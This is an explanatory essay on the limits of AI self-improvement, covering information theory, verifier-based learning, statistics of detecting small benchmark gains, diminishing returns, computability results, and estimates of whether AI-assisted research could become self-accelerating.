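I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a model's only evidence on a yes-or-no question is a report from someone who is right nine times in ten. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the report carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. The model can summarize the report or write a thousand training examples from it, but the total stays at or below 0.53.

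In practice, processing often loses information too. Zhang and colleagues review work on model collapse, in which each generation of models trains partly on the previous generation's output and the variety of the data shrinks. They also cite a finding that language models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback.

The inequality concerns information, though, and does not account for the computation needed to use it. The rules of Go fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position, so perfect play contains no information beyond the rules, but nobody can calculate it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started with the rules and no human games, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It could learn this way because the rules determine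 who won each game, which gave it a reliable way to check its play.

A model that can multiply but is bad at factoring could learn in the same way. It could factor 8,633 by multiplying pairs of numbers until it found 89 × 97, and training on many such solutions could improve its guesses. The model would gain an ability without learning a new fact about the world. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that self-improvement is strongest where something reliable checks the results.

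A checker also adds information when it has access to facts the model lacks. A gate that picks one of eight candidate edits, or none, has nine possible outcomes, so its choice supplies at most 3.2 bits per round. Marking 2,000 practice answers right or wrong can supply up to 2,000 bits. A self-editing model can therefore learn much more from graded answers than from the gate's choice of edit.

A few bits from a teacher can be enough for a learner to stop needing the teacher, if the learner already knows what kind of rule it is looking for. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example that uses the last three binary digits of a number. The teacher secretly chooses some of the three positions. For any number the learner asks about, the teacher adds up the digits in those positions and reveals whether the sum is odd. There are eight possible rules.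 Asking about 1, 2 and 4 (001, 010 and 100 in binary) tests each position separately and identifies the rule, so the learner can then work out the answer for every number without the teacher. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 leaves two possible rules. For example, "add the last two digits" and "look only at the third digit from the right" give the same answers for 3, 5 and 6 but different answers for 1.

### Measuring small gains

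Even a system that really improves may have trouble telling. The number of independent answers needed from each version to detect a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one when none exists. To detect a rise from 75 to 76 percent, the formula gives about 29,000 answers per version. SELFWRITE used 2,000 to measure a gain of 1.45 points. With Fan and colleagues' limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, comparing two versions on 29,000 answers each could take 950 million tokens.

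A paired test like the one Fan and colleagues used needs fewer answers, because problems where the two versions agree add no noise. The number needed is roughly 7.85 × d / (p₂ − p₁)², where d is the share of problems that exactly one version gets right.

| Problems on which the versions differ | Answers per version to confirm a one-point gain |
|---|---|
| 37% (independent answers) | 29,000 |
| 25% | 19,600 |
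| 10% | 7,800 |
| 5% | 3,900 |

Pairing helps less when a model picks its words partly at random, because two runs of the same model can then give different results on the same problem. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the others has an average accuracy of 75 percent, but two runs differ on 25 percent of the problems on average.

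Picking the best of many candidates by their test scores makes gains look larger than they are. Suppose eight candidates all have the same true accuracy as the current version, 75 percent, and each is scored on 2,000 independent answers. Each score will typically be off by about one percentage point, and the highest will on average be 1.4 points too high, or 2.4 points with 100 candidates. Testing the winner again on new problems corrects this, and the second test doesn't need to be larger when there are more candidates.

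A system can still improve without proof. Suppose that every proposed change truly adds or removes one point and that the system keeps any change that scores higher on 2,000 independent answers. It will keep 77 percent of the good changes and 23 percent of the bad ones. If good and bad changes are equally common, it gains an average of 0.27 points per proposal. If there are ten bad changes for every good one, it loses 0.14 points per proposal. The system could avoid this loss by keeping only changes that score more than two points higher. It would then keep 23 percent of the good changes and 1.4 percent of the bad ones, but it would gain less than 0.01 points per proposal. Noisy measurement is therefore a serious obstacle when most proposed changes are bad, but a mild one when half are good.

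### Diminishing returns

If each round gains half as much as the last, a first gain of 1.2 points can never grow to a total of more than 2.4 points (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + …), however many rounds follow. The gains also quickly become too small to confirm. The table starts from 75 percent accuracy and uses the formula for independent answers.

| Round | Gain | Total gain | Answers per version to confirm it |
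|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 1.2 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 78,000 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 309,000 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2.25 | 1.2 million |

Gains that shrink every round can still add up without limit. If round n added 1.2/n points, the gains would be 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, and their sum would eventually pass any number, although reaching 12 points would take more than 12,000 rounds. This requires a measure with no maximum score, unlike accuracy. The two series are identical for the first two rounds and would be hard to tell apart in a noisy five-round experiment.

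Whether each gain from self-modification is larger than the last depends on how much better the model has become at improving itself and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find. If the next improvement is twice as hard to find, a model that is 30 percent better at improving itself gains only 65 percent as much as before, and it would have to be more than twice as good to gain more. An edit that adds a point to a mathematics score is unlikely to help that much, but one that doubles the model's speed might, because the model could then test twice as many ideas in the same time.

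Such speedups run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already runs at 50 percent efficiency and so can at most double in speed. Speeding up one part of a process also means the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. If training has two stages of 50 hours each and AI makes one of them ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 55, and making that stage instant would save only five more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such progress to come in "growth spurts" that stall unless AI starts to speed up the slow part as well.

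Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. This fits the common complaint that AI agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty also note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort.

However, gains can continue for a long time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4 percent each. The Decoder reports that METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that people spent roughly 16 hours on each one-percent speedup, mostly on ideas that failed. METR also had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimized version. AI agents have made only small contributions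 so far. A narrow target can therefore yield gains for dozens of rounds, but in this contest the gains drew on new ideas from many people.

### The size of the network

A system that changes only its weights is limited by its architecture. A network with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 432 billion bits, or 54 gigabytes, which limits how many facts it can store. Its weights also have a finite number of possible settings, at most 2 to the power of 432 billion. On any fixed measure, at least one setting scores highest, so improvement must eventually stop.

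Nobody knows how far a trained model is from that best setting. Changing 0.016 percent of the weights in the looping Qwen model repaired it and raised its score on competition mathematics sixfold, so the distance can be large, at least when a model has an obvious fault.

The number of layers limits a network more directly. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a single pass through a standard transformer with limited numerical precision can do only the calculations that a circuit of fixed depth could do, however long the input. Problems that need more steps as they get longer may therefore be impossible to solve in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit because every new token adds another pass, but it takes more time, and no change to the weights can avoid that extra time.

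A system could instead add layers or design a better architecture, and it would then need more computing power to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds nothing. They point to evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They also offer another explanation, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power.

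### What computability theory rules out

Two papers from 2026 address whether any program could improve itself without limit. Lu considers a system that can consult some resource, such as a database or a teacher, and the class of yes-or-no problems that some program could solve with that resource, given unlimited time. He proves that the system can solve only problems in this class, however often it rewrites its solver, its tests and its improver. This is because one fixed program can simulate the whole process, including every rewrite. The proof assumes that answers are exact and that a program with access to the resource could compute every step of the process. Under these assumptions, calling a language model adds nothing to the class either, because a computer can simulate the model.

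Self-modification therefore can't solve problems that no program can solve with the same resource, such as deciding whether any given program that uses that resource will ever stop. In practice, this rules out almost nothing that people hope self-improving systems will do. Lu notes that the theorem doesn't cap practical gains. Membership in the class doesn't depend on speed, so an agent can keep getting faster by storing more answers for reuse without ever leaving the class.

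Lu's result on when to stop learning is more useful. In the example with three binary digits, the learner could stop asking the teacher after three questions because it knew the form of the rule. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out from arbitrary program code which questions would be enough. Guessing when to stop is risky. In one set of tests, learners stopped as soon as their predictions had settled, and 193 of 600 runs had error rates above the 2 percent target.

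Lu also tested a learner that revised its own program for choosing questions. After the common kinds of input changed, this learner could be certain of its answers on an average of 49.7 percent of inputs while it was still learning, compared with 9.4 percent for a learner whose program stayed frozen. But a simple hand-written rule, which always picked the question that looked most useful on the current sample, reached 53.2 percent with about a thirteenth of the main computation.

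The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equal or better ones. Zhang and colleagues build on this idea by proposing a similar threshold for self-improvement, the introspection threshold. A system above it contains a complete working description of itself. It can run that description for a limited number of steps, judge the result, and write a modified successor.

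Zhang and colleagues prove that any finite program able to make any chosen change to itself must contain a description of its own code, provided that nothing outside supplies that code and that the program computes its own changes. If the program accepts only changes that it can prove are beneficial, it behaves exactly like a Gödel machine, with the same guarantee and limitations. It is still a conjecture that a system needs this structure to keep modifying itself without outside help, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that having it would improve performance.

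They find no evidence that current language models meet the condition. In one experiment, models predicted their own settings no better than those of another system, although in another, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. They also argue that because weights are numbers, a model's picture of itself can only be approximate, and errors will build up over many rounds of self-modification.

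I don't think this threshold matters much in practice. A saved network is a finite string of bits, and a program can copy it exactly. In the self-editing experiments, the Python environment gave the model access to its weights, so the model didn't need to contain a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues reasonably regard such help as a sign that the system isn't autonomous, but it is easy to give a program access to its own files. The models in those experiments lacked an understanding of what the weights do.

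### Training a successor instead

Most of these limits loosen when AI systems help people train the next model instead of editing themselves. The successor can be larger and can learn from new data, and people can replace the tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this has developed at the company, which makes the Claude models. People first wrote all the code, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. Chen and colleagues report that by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, while the choice of research directions remained the bottleneck.

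Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

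The first number compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so this number is 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. On past trends, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, which makes the third number 6.5. The second number must then be at least 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

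One estimate of how close the field is compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, so the product is roughly 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold increase over the same 16 points. The estimate treats the self-reported fourfold figure as very likely too high, so the true product is probably lower.

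The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Research effort may now be more than tripling each year, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort were growing ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the first number would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would double to about 31 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because recent improvements have helped researchers much more than early ones did. They expect any acceleration to come first in skills that are easy to check, such as programming, and it might not spread to the rest of the economy.

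In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
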